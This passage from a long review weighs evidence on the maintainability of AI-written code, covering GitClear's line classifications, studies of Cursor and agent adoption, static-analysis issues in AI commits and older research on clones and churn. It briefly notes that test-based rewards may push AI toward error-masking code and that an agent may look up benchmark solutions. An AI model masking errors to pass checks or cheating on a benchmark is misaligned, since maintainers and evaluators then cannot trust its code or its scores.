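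A score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the patches, because a mergeable patch can lose marks for style and an unmergeable one always scores zero. Blockers also include functional errors, so a low score, like METR's headline figure, doesn't separate faulty code from code that is hard to maintain. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run also scores zero if the agent used the internet unfairly, for example by looking up the solution.

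Another reason for caution is that Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin. It also keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily check the grading. One of the criteria might discourage good structure. To prevent needless rewriting, the benchmark limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. But moving `parse_date` into a shared file touches more of the project than pasting a copy does, so a limit that the task's author sets too tightly would favour the copy.

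Newer models seem to write better code. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. METR's figure of roughly half may therefore be too high for small fixes by the best models of late 2026. But on the larger changes in FrontierCode 2.0, even the leading model loses more than half the marks.

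## What do GitClear's repository analyses report, and what is disputed about them?

A repository's history shows what developers did with their code after writing it, whereas a maintainer reviewing one patch has to guess how much trouble it will cause later. The best-known analyses of such histories come from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring and reviewing developers' work. Since January 2024, it has reported that developers paste more code and rearrange less of it than they did before AI assistants became common. GitClear's data show a large trend but are much weaker evidence of its cause.

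### How GitClear classifies a changed line

Developers save their work in *commits*, which are sets of changes in the project's history. Most tools treat every changed line in a commit as either added or deleted. Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, GitClear's first report on AI, used finer categories. Suppose a developer makes the following commit to the accounting program from the earlier examples (without the import statements that Python would also need):

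```diff
bank.py
-def parse_date(text):
-    day, month, year = text.split("/")
-    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
-    print(rows)
-    balance = 0
+    balance = opening_balance
+    log.info("Import finished")

dates.py
+def parse_date(text):
+    day, month, year = text.split("/")
+    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))

invoices.py
+    invoice.due = parse_date(row["due"])
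+    log.info("Import finished")

receipts.py
+    log.info("Import finished")
```

An ordinary tool would show five deletions and eight additions. Under GitClear's definitions, the lines sort like this:

| Line | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The three lines of `parse_date` | Moved | The developer cut them from one file and pasted them unchanged into another |
| `print(rows)` | Deleted | It disappears and nobody restores it for at least two weeks |
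| `balance = ...` | Updated | An existing line changes by about three words or fewer |
| `invoice.due = ...` | Added | It is new and unlike the other lines |
| `log.info(...)`, three times | Copy/pasted | Identical lines enter several files or functions in one commit |

If each moved line counts once, this commit has nine changed lines, of which a third are moved and a third copy/pasted. Two other types are *find/replaced* lines, where the developer swaps the same text in three or more places, and *no-ops*, which are trivial changes such as extra white space. Harding and Kloster left out no-ops. GitClear adds in its product documentation that a line must appear in at least three places to count as copy/pasted, and that the software ignores language keywords and phrases that recur hundreds of times in a repository.

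GitClear counts churn separately, over a two-week window, so a line can be both added and churned. Later GitClear reports also count duplicated blocks, which are runs of five or more repeated lines.

Harding and Kloster read moved lines as a sign of refactoring because developers usually move code when they reorganize it. As a product grows, developers move code from the feature it was written for into a module that new features can share. The commit above moves `parse_date` in this way.

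Neither measure of duplication would catch the second date parser from the earlier example. Its author copies an old function into one new place, so the pasted lines appear only once in the commit and count as added. The function is also too short to count as a five-line block. Harding and Kloster acknowledge that they probably find only a fraction of all pasting because they look for repeats only within a commit.

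### The figures from 2020 to 2025

The first report covers 153 million lines that developers changed between January 2020 and December 2023. About two thirds of the data came from private companies and one third from open-source projects, mostly those of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the period to December 2024 and the sample to 211 million lines. A later slide deck, GitClear's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI*, has figures for 2025 from a sample of 116 million lines.

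| Share of changed lines | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 39.5% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| Deleted | 19.0% | 21.1% | 21.5% |
| Updated | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Moved | 24.8% | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| Copy/pasted | 8.4% | 10.5% | 16.9% |
| Find/replaced | 3.4% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Churn (counted separately) | 3.6% | 5.5% | 5.1% |

The first two columns come from Harding and Kloster, and the last comes from the slides. The biggest changes are in moved and copy/pasted lines, and GitClear announced 2024 as the first year in which copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved lines. In *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, Bowley noted that the moved share fell below 10% that year, a drop of 44% from 2023. The blogger Igor Maric gives the copy/pasted share for 2024 as 12.3%. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) reported an eightfold rise during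 2024 in duplicated blocks of five or more lines.

Churn has followed a different course. The first report's most widely repeated claim was a forecast that churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Copilot Research Finds 'Downward Pressure on Code Quality'* (2024) quoted it. Harding and Kloster produced the forecast by asking a version of GPT-4 to fit a quadratic curve to the figures for 2022 and 2023. Two points can't determine a quadratic curve, and the model's output included a warning that the errors could be large. The forecast for 2024 was 7.1%, but the slides give only 5.1% for 2025. The moved share, by contrast, fell further than the same method predicted, to well below the 13.4% forecast for 2024.

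### The June 2026 report

GitClear's largest analysis, *The AI Code Quality Maintainability Gap*, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) and ITWeb both report that moved lines fell 70%, duplicated blocks rose 81% and error-masking constructs rose 47%. If moved lines fell from their 2023 share of 16.9%, their share is now about 5%, which fits the earlier series. LeadDev calls the baseline "pre-AI", but the data begin in 2023, when Harding and Kloster assumed that 30% of developers already used AI.

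*Error masking* is code that suppresses the signs of a problem without dealing with the cause. In the accounting program it might look like this:

```python
try:
    invoice.date = read_invoice_date(text)
except ValueError:
    invoice.date = None
```

These lines would hide the crash that exposed the forgotten second parser in the earlier example. The import would continue, and the invoice would have no date. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that AI strongly prefers code that nobody will label as defective. Rewards from hidden tests may encourage the same preference. But the count includes both sensible and careless error handling, and Harding complains that maintainers later have to work out which is which.

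Harding was more positive about some of the other measures, telling LeadDev, "It's encouraging that the duplication didn't increase as much and churn only somewhat." He was more surprised by how broad the pattern was, especially by how little developers now maintain old code. Changes to code untouched for more than a year had fallen 74% since 2023.

### Did AI cause the trend?

In the first report, Harding and Kloster assumed that 0% of developers used Copilot in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, without measuring who used AI. They found a correlation of 0.98 between these assumed rates and churn. With only four yearly values, almost anything that grew steadily would correlate with churn about as strongly. For example, the number of repositories in their sample rose from 497 to 1,294 over the same years, and the correlation between that number and churn is 0.94.

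Bowley suggests that large layoffs at technology companies may also explain some of the decline in quality. The growth of the sample is another possible explanation, because newly added repositories may differ from the old ones in age, language or coding habits. Robryk, a Mastodon commenter who had read only the report's abstract, made a version of this argument. For an average to change, robryk wrote, "you don't need to change any of the averaged ratios but just their weights."

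For example, suppose that moved lines make up 25% of changes at careful companies and 5% at hasty ones. If each group writes half the code, the average is 15%. If AI then helps the hasty companies write more, until they produce 80% of the code, the average falls to 9%, although neither group has changed how it works. AI would then have contributed to the trend without making any individual developer more careless.

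Harding and Kloster proposed a way AI might cause the trend directly. Assistants in 2023 suggested new code as a developer typed, which the developer accepted with the tab key, but they never suggested moving, updating or deleting code. This explanation is plausible for those tools, but a coding agent can do all three, so we can infer little from the early figures about agents or the rewards used to train them.

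### What direct measures of AI use found

In 2025 GitClear began collecting usage data directly from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) uses this data to compare 2,172 developer-weeks of work at commercial teams between September and December 2025, grouped by how heavily the developer had used AI.

| Per week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
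|---|---|---|---|
| Durable code (Diff Delta) | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Minutes of colleagues' review time | 133 | 416 | 482 |

*Diff Delta* is GitClear's score for durable change. A deleted line earns up to 25 points, an updated line up to 20 and an added line up to 10, while moved and copy/pasted lines earn none. Pasting code therefore can't inflate the score, but moving a function such as `parse_date` into a shared file doesn't raise it either.

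Harding reports that heavy AI users produce 4 to 10 times more durable code and about 9 times more churn, but he warns against attributing the difference to AI. Heavy users are more often senior engineers, who work across more of the codebase, and more often work at startups, where the median developer produces 89% more durable code than at large companies. Developers also use AI more in weeks when they are already productive. Regular users' own output had risen by only about 25% from a year earlier. The power-user group was too small for reliable conclusions.

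These data answer the objection that GitClear was only guessing at AI use. Comparing the same people with themselves a year earlier also avoids most of the problem of a changing sample, but Harding's 25% figure from that comparison covers only output. His multiples for churn and pasting still come from comparing different people.

Another weakness of the churn figure is that it depends on how often developers commit. Regular users produced 9.4 times as many churned lines as non-users and 4.2 times as much output, so they churned 2.2 times as much for the same output. But they also committed about five times as often. As robryk pointed out, churn counts a rewrite only if the developer committed the first version, so someone who commits every hour leaves a record of drafts that would not appear if they committed once a week. Harding also lists changing requirements among the ordinary causes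 of churn.

The duplication result is even weaker evidence against AI. Regular users pasted 4.1 times as many lines, almost exactly in proportion to their greater output. If AI use made developers duplicate more, they should have pasted more per unit of output. Harding attributes this to the heaviest users being experienced developers who remove duplicates before anyone else sees them. That may be right, but the same figures would appear if AI had little effect on pasting. Harding predicts that by the end of 2026, as junior and mid-level developers use AI more, duplication will be highest among moderate users and lower among the lightest and heaviest users, which could help to decide between the two explanations.

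The June 2026 report also measures AI use. LeadDev gives the share of AI-assisted commits as one quarter, which seems too small to explain a 70% fall in the share of moved lines. If all commits were the same size, and AI-assisted ones contained no moved lines while the rest contained as many as before, the moved share would fall by only 25%. For it to fall by 70%, AI-assisted commits would have to contain 70% of all changed lines, which would make them seven times as large as the rest. If one quarter is an average since 2023, the AI-assisted share in 2026 is probably higher and the discrepancy smaller. Otherwise, either GitClear fails to detect much of the AI use, or developers now move less code even when they work without AI.

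Studies that follow adopters of AI alongside similar developers who don't adopt it are better suited to separating these explanations.

### Are developers really refactoring less?

The share of moved lines can fall without a drop in refactoring. Harding and Kloster's appendix lists 9.04 million moved lines in both 2021 and 2023, and the share fell because other kinds of change grew. But the number of people in the sample rose from 17,577 to 21,700, so moved lines per person fell by 19%, from about 515 to 417. Copy/pasted lines per person rose by 47%. The trend in the first report therefore still holds per person, though the drop in moved code is smaller than the shares suggest.

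The objection is harder to sustain by 2025, when the moved share in the slides had fallen to 6.9%, from 20.6% in 2022. For each developer to be moving as much code as before, each would have to change three times as many lines. GitClear reports that development speed rose 5–45% over those years, depending on the metric. Speed isn't the same as lines changed, but a tripling looks unlikely, so developers probably move less code than they used to.

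Whether they also refactor less depends on how reliably moved lines indicate refactoring. Suppose a developer deletes the second date parser and makes the invoice import call `parse_date` instead. Under GitClear's definitions, this counts as three deleted lines, one updated line and no moved lines, even though it is the refactoring the program needed. A developer who calls `parse_date` from the start produces one added line. Splitting a file in two for no good reason, however, produces hundreds of moved lines. *You don’t need a Git analytics tool*, published by the rival vendor Swarmia, makes the general point without naming GitClear: "you can’t deduce the type of work from a Git diff."

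The June 2026 report includes a closer measure of reuse than moved lines, which GitClear calls functional connectivity. It counts how often new commits call other functions, and it fell by 35%, half as much as moved lines did. This supports Harding's view that developers reuse less code, but suggests that moved lines exaggerate the change. The 74% fall in changes to old code is harder to interpret, because a sample with more young projects would have less old code to change.

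### GitClear's interests and its private data

GitClear sells code quality metrics, so it benefits when managers worry about code quality. It sells them through a page titled *Code quality metrics based on 2024 breakthrough AI research*, and Harding and Kloster end their report by recommending analytics tools, including their own. In notes on how to present the next report, GitClear (2025) suggested themes such as "The year that copy/paste won" and argued that companies funding AI have no incentive to discuss its risks.

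GitHub sells Copilot, so it has the opposite interest. It ran its own randomized trial and reported that Copilot made code more readable and maintainable. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot research claims code quality gains in addition to productivity* (2024) presents this as an answer to reports like GitClear's. GitHub hypothesized that other studies had missed the improvement for reasons unrelated to the tool.

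Harding acknowledges that GitClear's earlier findings mostly suited AI sceptics, and says the company will report benefits just as readily. The January 2026 analysis is some evidence for this, because it found a gain in output and no excess pasting. But GitClear sells measurement, so it can profit from favourable findings about AI as well as unfavourable ones.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can't repeat the analyses. Harding and Kloster published their yearly totals and database queries, which make the calculations per person possible. Anyone can also compare two files in GitClear's *Rich Diff Checker* and see how the software classifies each line. But most of the code belongs to private companies, and outsiders can't check how it was sampled or whether it was classified correctly.

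Such a check would be useful because GitClear's published figures don't always agree. Churn in 2022 was 4.0% in the first report and 3.3% in the later slides. Copy/pasted lines made up 16.9% of changes in 2025 according to the slides, but 18% according to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*. The largest conflict is over duplicated blocks, where an eightfold rise in 2024 alone is hard to reconcile with an 81% rise between 2023 and 2026, unless GitClear changed its sample or counting method.

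## What do studies that compare AI adopters with others find?

A trend over time, such as the fall in moved lines that GitClear measured, can't establish its own cause, because many other things changed over the same years. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers need to estimate what would have happened to the same projects without it. They usually do this using similar projects that didn't adopt AI, with a method called *difference-in-differences*.

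Suppose that one group of projects has 100 code warnings on average before it adopts an AI tool and 150 a year later. A second group never adopts the tool and goes from 80 warnings to 100 over the same year. The adopters gained 50 warnings and the others gained 20, so the estimated effect of the tool is

$$(150 - 100) - (100 - 80) = 30.$$

Because projects differ in size, the studies below mostly compare proportions. The adopters went from 100 to 150, while the other group grew by 25%. With the same 25% growth, the adopters would have reached 125, so their actual figure is 20% higher than that.

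The two groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the tool they would have grown at the same rate. Researchers can't observe this directly, and checking that the groups grew at the same rate before adoption doesn't prove they would have continued to. If a team adopts AI because it is about to build something large and complicated, the method will attribute the resulting complexity to the tool.

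### GitHub projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can change several files at once and run commands. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) identified 806 GitHub projects that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025. They searched for the configuration files that give Cursor its instructions, and dated each project's adoption from the first commit of such a file. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors and 209 commits.

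To find comparable projects, they estimated each project's likelihood of adopting Cursor from its age and its activity over the previous months. They then matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language. This produced 1,380 controls, and the main estimate uses 1,172 of them. Before adoption, the adopters still averaged 1,076 pull requests and the controls 266, but projects vary so widely that this gap is within the usual limits for matching.

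The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, commits rose by 55% and projects added roughly three to five times as many lines as expected without Cursor. Commits were still up 14.5% in the second month, but after that neither measure was significantly above the expected level.

The quality measures stayed worse for the six months that the monthly estimates cover. On average, warnings from SonarQube, a static analysis tool, rose by 30%. *Cognitive complexity*, a score for how hard code's branches and loops are to follow, rose by 42%. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly. But SonarQube usually counts a block as duplicated only if it has at least 10 repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens (words and symbols), so it would miss the second date parser.

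A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much the team used it, so He and colleagues repeated the analysis on projects where the people who edited these files had also made at least 80% of the commits. The rises in warnings and complexity were larger in those projects, as expected if Cursor caused them. At least 382 of the adopters also showed signs of other AI tools, mostly GitHub Copilot, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers already used, not the effect of using AI compared with using none.

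A more serious problem is that the results depend on which version of the method is used. In the appendix, He and colleagues analyze the same data with two other versions. One also finds significant rises, of 18% in warnings and 26% in complexity. The other, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, finds falls of 10% and 4%, neither distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues suggest that this version lacks statistical power because many monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects. That can't be the whole explanation, because its standard error implies a 95% range for complexity of about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of 42%. The two versions also adjust for project characteristics differently, and statisticians don't agree on which way is better here. The headline percentages therefore make the quality findings look more secure than they are, and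 He and colleagues advise caution.

### Do larger codebases explain the rise?

SonarQube's warning counts and complexity scores are totals for the whole project. If a project doubles in size and the new code is as good as the old, both totals will roughly double. Developers would then have more code to maintain, but the increase would not mean that AI writes worse code.

The main estimates control for lines of code and other variables. He and colleagues also fitted a second model that controls for codebase size, the number of lines added that month and the previous month's level of warnings or complexity. In this model, codebase size explains most of the variation in warnings and complexity. Cursor has no significant effect on warnings, but complexity is still 9% higher than in similar projects without Cursor.

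The extra warnings may therefore come mostly from writing more code, but the extra complexity does not. He and colleagues conclude that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex than human-written code. The model behind the 9% figure holds last month's complexity fixed, which leaves out whatever had already built up, so the 9% can't be read as what remains of the 42%. The model also can't distinguish needlessly complicated code from code that solves a harder problem.

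In the same kind of model, complexity appears to slow later work. According to the paper's text, doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, but the coefficient in its table implies about 39%. Using the table's coefficient, the measured 42% rise in complexity would cut new lines by about 22%. That reduction matters, but it is far too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared. Complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain, which He and colleagues consider unlikely. They think many developers probably tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less.

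### What changed with autonomous agents?

Editor assistants work alongside a developer, while autonomous agents can produce a whole pull request. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to projects that had accepted agents as contributors. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent and included only projects with at least ten. They separated the 401 projects with no visible earlier use of an AI editor from the 117 that had used one.

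The table sets their average effects beside those of the Cursor study. "n.s." means that the result was not statistically significant.

| Change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (n.s.) | +36.3% | +3.1% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (n.s.) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (n.s.) |
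| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (n.s.) | +7.9% (n.s.) | −0.9% (n.s.) |

In projects new to AI, the gain in speed from agents lasted longer than the gain from Cursor had. Six months later, these projects were still adding at least 49% more lines than expected. Projects that already used an AI editor got little or no lasting gain in speed from agents, but their complexity rose just as much.

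The last column is weaker evidence than it appears that complexity can grow without faster output, because complexity in those projects was already significantly above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request. Some of the rise may have come from the AI editor, or from whatever led the team to try agents. This group also had only 73 controls. Agarwal and colleagues call the differences before adoption concerning, but don't consider them a clear violation of the method's main assumption.

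*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed these projects to see whether written instructions for the AI make a difference. It compared projects with and without committed files describing the project's conventions for AI tools, such as a rule to reuse existing helper functions. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively.

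The evidence that a few pages of instructions halve the damage is weak. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the gap in complexity at about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Projects with instructions were also more popular, averaging 4,907 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) against 831, and probably had stricter maintainers. Some may have added the instructions only after adopting agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

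Their figures also make the effect on duplication less certain. The duplicated share rose significantly in both groups, by 15% without instructions and 14% with them. Agarwal and colleagues had found a non-significant rise of 8% for all projects new to AI.

### Static-analysis issues in AI-written commits

Project-wide totals don't show which lines the AI wrote. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced individual problems to 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub repositories. They identified these commits by the account names, author names, email addresses and co-author credits that the tools leave in a project's history. In a random sample of 100, they confirmed the attribution of all 99 commits that they could still check. The method misses AI code that a developer commits without any of these markers.

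For every commit, they ran static analysis on the changed files as they stood before and after it. A new issue counted as introduced by the commit only if it was on a line that the commit had changed. This produced 484,366 issues:

- 89.3% were *code smells*, which are patterns that make code harder to understand or change, such as unused variables.
- 6.0% were correctness issues, such as using a variable that doesn't exist.
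- 4.7% were security issues.

The most common issue was an exception handler that catches every kind of error, much like the error masking that GitClear counts. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, ranging from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Those commits had an average of about 17 issues each.

Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still there. The survival rate was about the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%), even though the older ones had had more time to disappear. Perhaps developers fix most issues early or not at all, but this is only a guess, because the age groups come from different periods and projects. An issue could also disappear without being repaired, because somebody deleted the file.

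The study doesn't report how many issues human commits introduce in the same repositories, or how many of those survive, so it can't show whether AI-written code is worse. If 30% of human-introduced issues survived, for example, the 22.7% survival rate for AI-introduced issues would be the lower of the two.

AI commits also removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, 439,817 against 432,748. This weakens the claim that they steadily add code smells to codebases, though the counting rules may favour the AI. An issue counts as fixed if the software can't find it near its old position, but it counts as new only if it is on a changed line. If a commit pushes an old issue far down a file, the software could count it as fixed without also counting it as new. For correctness and security, AI commits introduced more issues than they fixed.

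Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the issues the tools reported were real, and that in about 85% of cases the software had correctly identified whether an issue survived. Because the analysis examines each changed file separately, it is poorly suited to finding duplication across files, such as a second date parser when one already exists elsewhere.

### A company that set out to double its output

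In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's usage logs show when each developer used Cursor or Claude Code, which is better evidence of AI use than a configuration file.

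By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. This 109% increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months, their preferred estimate was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain because it grows with use.

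The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the extra pull requests did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The usual warning signs changed little. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate declined from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

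However, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The steady merge rate is therefore weak evidence that quality held steady, because the people deciding what to merge were looking less closely.

### Why a flat revert rate doesn't rule out technical debt

Developers revert a change when it causes trouble that they notice and can trace. The second date parser causes no trouble when it is merged. A year later, when the date format changes and invoices go wrong, the team might revert the format change because it triggered the errors. The pull request that added the second parser would still count as a success. The revert rate therefore misses much the same problems as a pass-to-pass test.

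Timing makes this worse. The share of the company's pull requests written by AI rose fastest after November 2025 and reached about 90% by April 2026, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended. The gain in output was also concentrated in repositories created since 2022 (44%, against a non-significant 12% in older ones), where debt has had less time to build up.

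At the usage levels of April 2026, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer at the company had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones that came with AI-written code. Their two-week check would also miss fixes made by another developer or made months later. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they "cannot rule out quality costs."

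### The DORA surveys

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals each year about how their teams work and how well they deliver software. It distinguishes *throughput*, which is how quickly and how often changes reach users, from *stability*, which is how rarely those changes fail and need repair. In the 2024 survey, greater use of AI went with lower throughput and lower stability. In the 2025 survey, it went with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

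These surveys cover many more organizations than the company study, and they suggest its steady revert rate may not be typical. But they rely on self-reports, and a correlation between AI use and stability doesn't show which caused which. Comparisons with non-users are also becoming difficult, since 90% of respondents used AI by 2025. Stability also differs from maintainability, since one wrong setting can make a release of well-structured code fail.

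| Study | Design | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues on Cursor | 806 adopting projects with matched controls | Speed, warnings, complexity | Two-month gain in speed; warnings +30%, complexity +42% | One alternative method finds no rise in either |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 518 projects that adopted agents, with matched controls | Same | Faster only without an earlier AI editor; complexity +35% to +43% | Some differences before adoption |
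| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Same projects, with and without instructions for AI | Same | Complexity +27% with instructions, +53% without | Gap could be chance or better maintainers |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,600 AI-written commits | Static-analysis issues | 89.3% code smells; 22.7% of tracked issues survive | No human comparison |
| He and colleagues on one company | 802 developers before and after adopting AI | Pull requests, reverts, review | Output 2.09 times baseline; reverts flat | No measure of maintainability |
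| DORA, 2024 and 2025 | Yearly surveys | Throughput, stability | Stability lower in both years; throughput link turned positive | Self-reported correlations |

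## Do duplication, churn and complexity predict real maintenance cost?

A 42% rise in complexity after a project adopts Cursor matters only if complex code takes longer to change or breaks more often. The same goes for the pasted lines and churn that GitClear counts. If these measures don't predict later work, a reward can safely ignore them. Researchers have tested the connection mostly on human-written code, by comparing the metrics with recorded defects and, more rarely, with hours of work.

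### Duplication and missed fixes

A developer corrected one copy of the duplicated date parser and missed the other. In *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2017, first published in 2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues measured how often this happens in five systems in everyday use: three in C#, one in Java and one in Cobol. They searched for clones whose copies had come to differ by a few statements. The systems' developers then said whether each difference was deliberate and, if it wasn't, whether it was a fault.

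Of 1,427 groups of clones, 724 contained copies that differed. The developers classed 203 of these differences as unintentional, and 107 of those as faults. Of these faults, 17 could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused misbehaviour that users could see, and 46 caused problems that users would not notice. In one case, only one of two copies of a function checked for a missing list, so the other could crash.

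An unintentional difference was therefore a fault about half the time, but only about one clone group in thirteen had a confirmed fault. The rate also depended on whether developers knew about the copies. The Cobol maintainers routinely searched for duplicates when they changed something, and the paper reports faults in only 3% of their differing groups, against 12% to 23% in the other systems. Part of that gap seems to be an arithmetic error. The 3% comes from dividing five faults by all 151 differing groups, but the developers rated only 68 of them. Dividing by 68 gives 7%.

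It is less certain that cloned code has more faults than other code. Juergens and colleagues found an average of 48 faults per thousand lines in the passages where clones differed, but had no figures for the rest of the same systems. They compared that average with a published range of 0.1 to 50, which includes it.

Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016) followed up in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* by studying three Java systems at a German engineering company, using faults the company had recorded. Of the differing clones, 17% contained such a fault, and developers had fixed half of these faults in every copy. Wagner and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies and concluded that differing clones don't seem more fault-prone overall than other code. In one of those studies, which covered four open-source projects, faults in cloned code took about as much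 effort to fix as faults elsewhere.

### When copying is the better design

Sharing code has its own cost, because every part of the program that uses a shared function depends on it. Suppose the bank switches to American dates while suppliers keep the day first and start using dashes. A developer who insists on a single parser might write this:

```python
def parse_date(text, source):
    if source == "bank":
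        month, day, year = text.split("/")
    elif source == "invoice":
        day, month, year = text.replace("-", "/").split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

Anyone who changes the invoice format now has to edit a function that the bank import also uses, and test both imports. The two formats never had a reason to change together, so the abstraction was premature. Removing the duplicate also improved the duplication metric but raised cyclomatic complexity from 1 to 3.

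Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *“Cloning considered harmful” considered harmful*, describe this trade-off in real projects. When Linux developers needed a driver for a new family of hardware, they sometimes copied the driver for similar hardware and adapted it. Extending the old driver would have meant retesting it on older devices, which can be difficult and slow. Kapser and Godfrey also cite a web application whose developers removed much of its duplication. Afterwards, a single change required testing a far larger part of the program.

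To see how common good cloning is, they classified clones from the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet, taking two samples from each with different minimum clone lengths. Their figure of "as many as 71%" of clones helping maintainability comes from the highest of the four samples. The others are 42%, 33% and 57%, and the 57% should be 46%, because it includes eight clones that their own table labels incidental, meaning that the code was already as abstract as it could be. The share they judged harmful ranged from 14% to 57%. One of the two researchers made all these judgments, and nobody measured how long the clones took to maintain.

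The differences between types of clone are more informative than the totals. All 19 clones that adapted code to another platform were good, while 25 of the 33 exact copies were harmful. The second date parser is an exact copy apart from its name and had no planned reason to diverge, so it is among the clones that Kapser and Godfrey would usually remove. In *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!* (2021), Godfrey and Kapser recommend deciding whether to remove a clone by considering the developer's intent, the likely risk and possible safeguards, none of which a count of duplicated lines includes.

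### Churn and defects in Windows Server 2003

The best-known evidence on churn comes from Microsoft. *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a bundle of updates. For each of 2,465 binaries, the compiled files built from 45 million lines of code, it related the amount of change between the two versions to the number of defects per thousand lines in the service pack.

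The total amount of change predicted almost nothing. A model using such totals explained about 5% of the variation in defect density ($R^2 = 0.052$). A model using eight relative measures explained 81%. One of these was

$$\text{relative churn} = \frac{\text{lines added or changed}}{\text{total lines in the new version}}.$$

Changing 500 lines rewrites half of a 1,000-line component but only 0.5% of a 100,000-line one. Other relative measures included the share of files that changed and the weeks of editing per file. Nagappan and Ball fitted a model based on the relative measures to two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict the defect density of the rest. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.93.

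Relative churn may predict defect density so well partly because both are divided by the number of lines, which can make them rise and fall together. But the share of files that changed doesn't use the number of lines, and its rank correlation with defect density was still 0.87.

These results don't validate GitClear's churn figures, because the two definitions are so different. Nagappan and Ball counted all lines added or changed between two releases, including new features, while GitClear counts only lines reworked within two weeks. If a developer adds a component of 1,000 lines and nobody touches it again, its relative churn is 100% by Nagappan and Ball's definition and zero by GitClear's.

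Neither definition of churn depends on why the code changed. A badly designed component may need many fixes, and its churn is then a symptom of its defects. But suppose a developer asks an agent for three versions of an invoice import, each 100 lines long, commits them one after another, and keeps the third because it is the simplest. GitClear would count 200 of the 300 lines as churn. Another developer who needed three attempts to get the import working would have the same figure. As agents make it easier to try several designs, more churn may come from such experiments, and the relationship that Nagappan and Ball found in 2005 may weaken.

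### File size, code smells and hours of work

Defects are only part of maintenance cost. Technical debt also slows down ordinary changes, but researchers rarely have a tidier version of the same program for comparison. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues could compare versions in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* because four companies had each built the same web-based information system in Java from the same specification.

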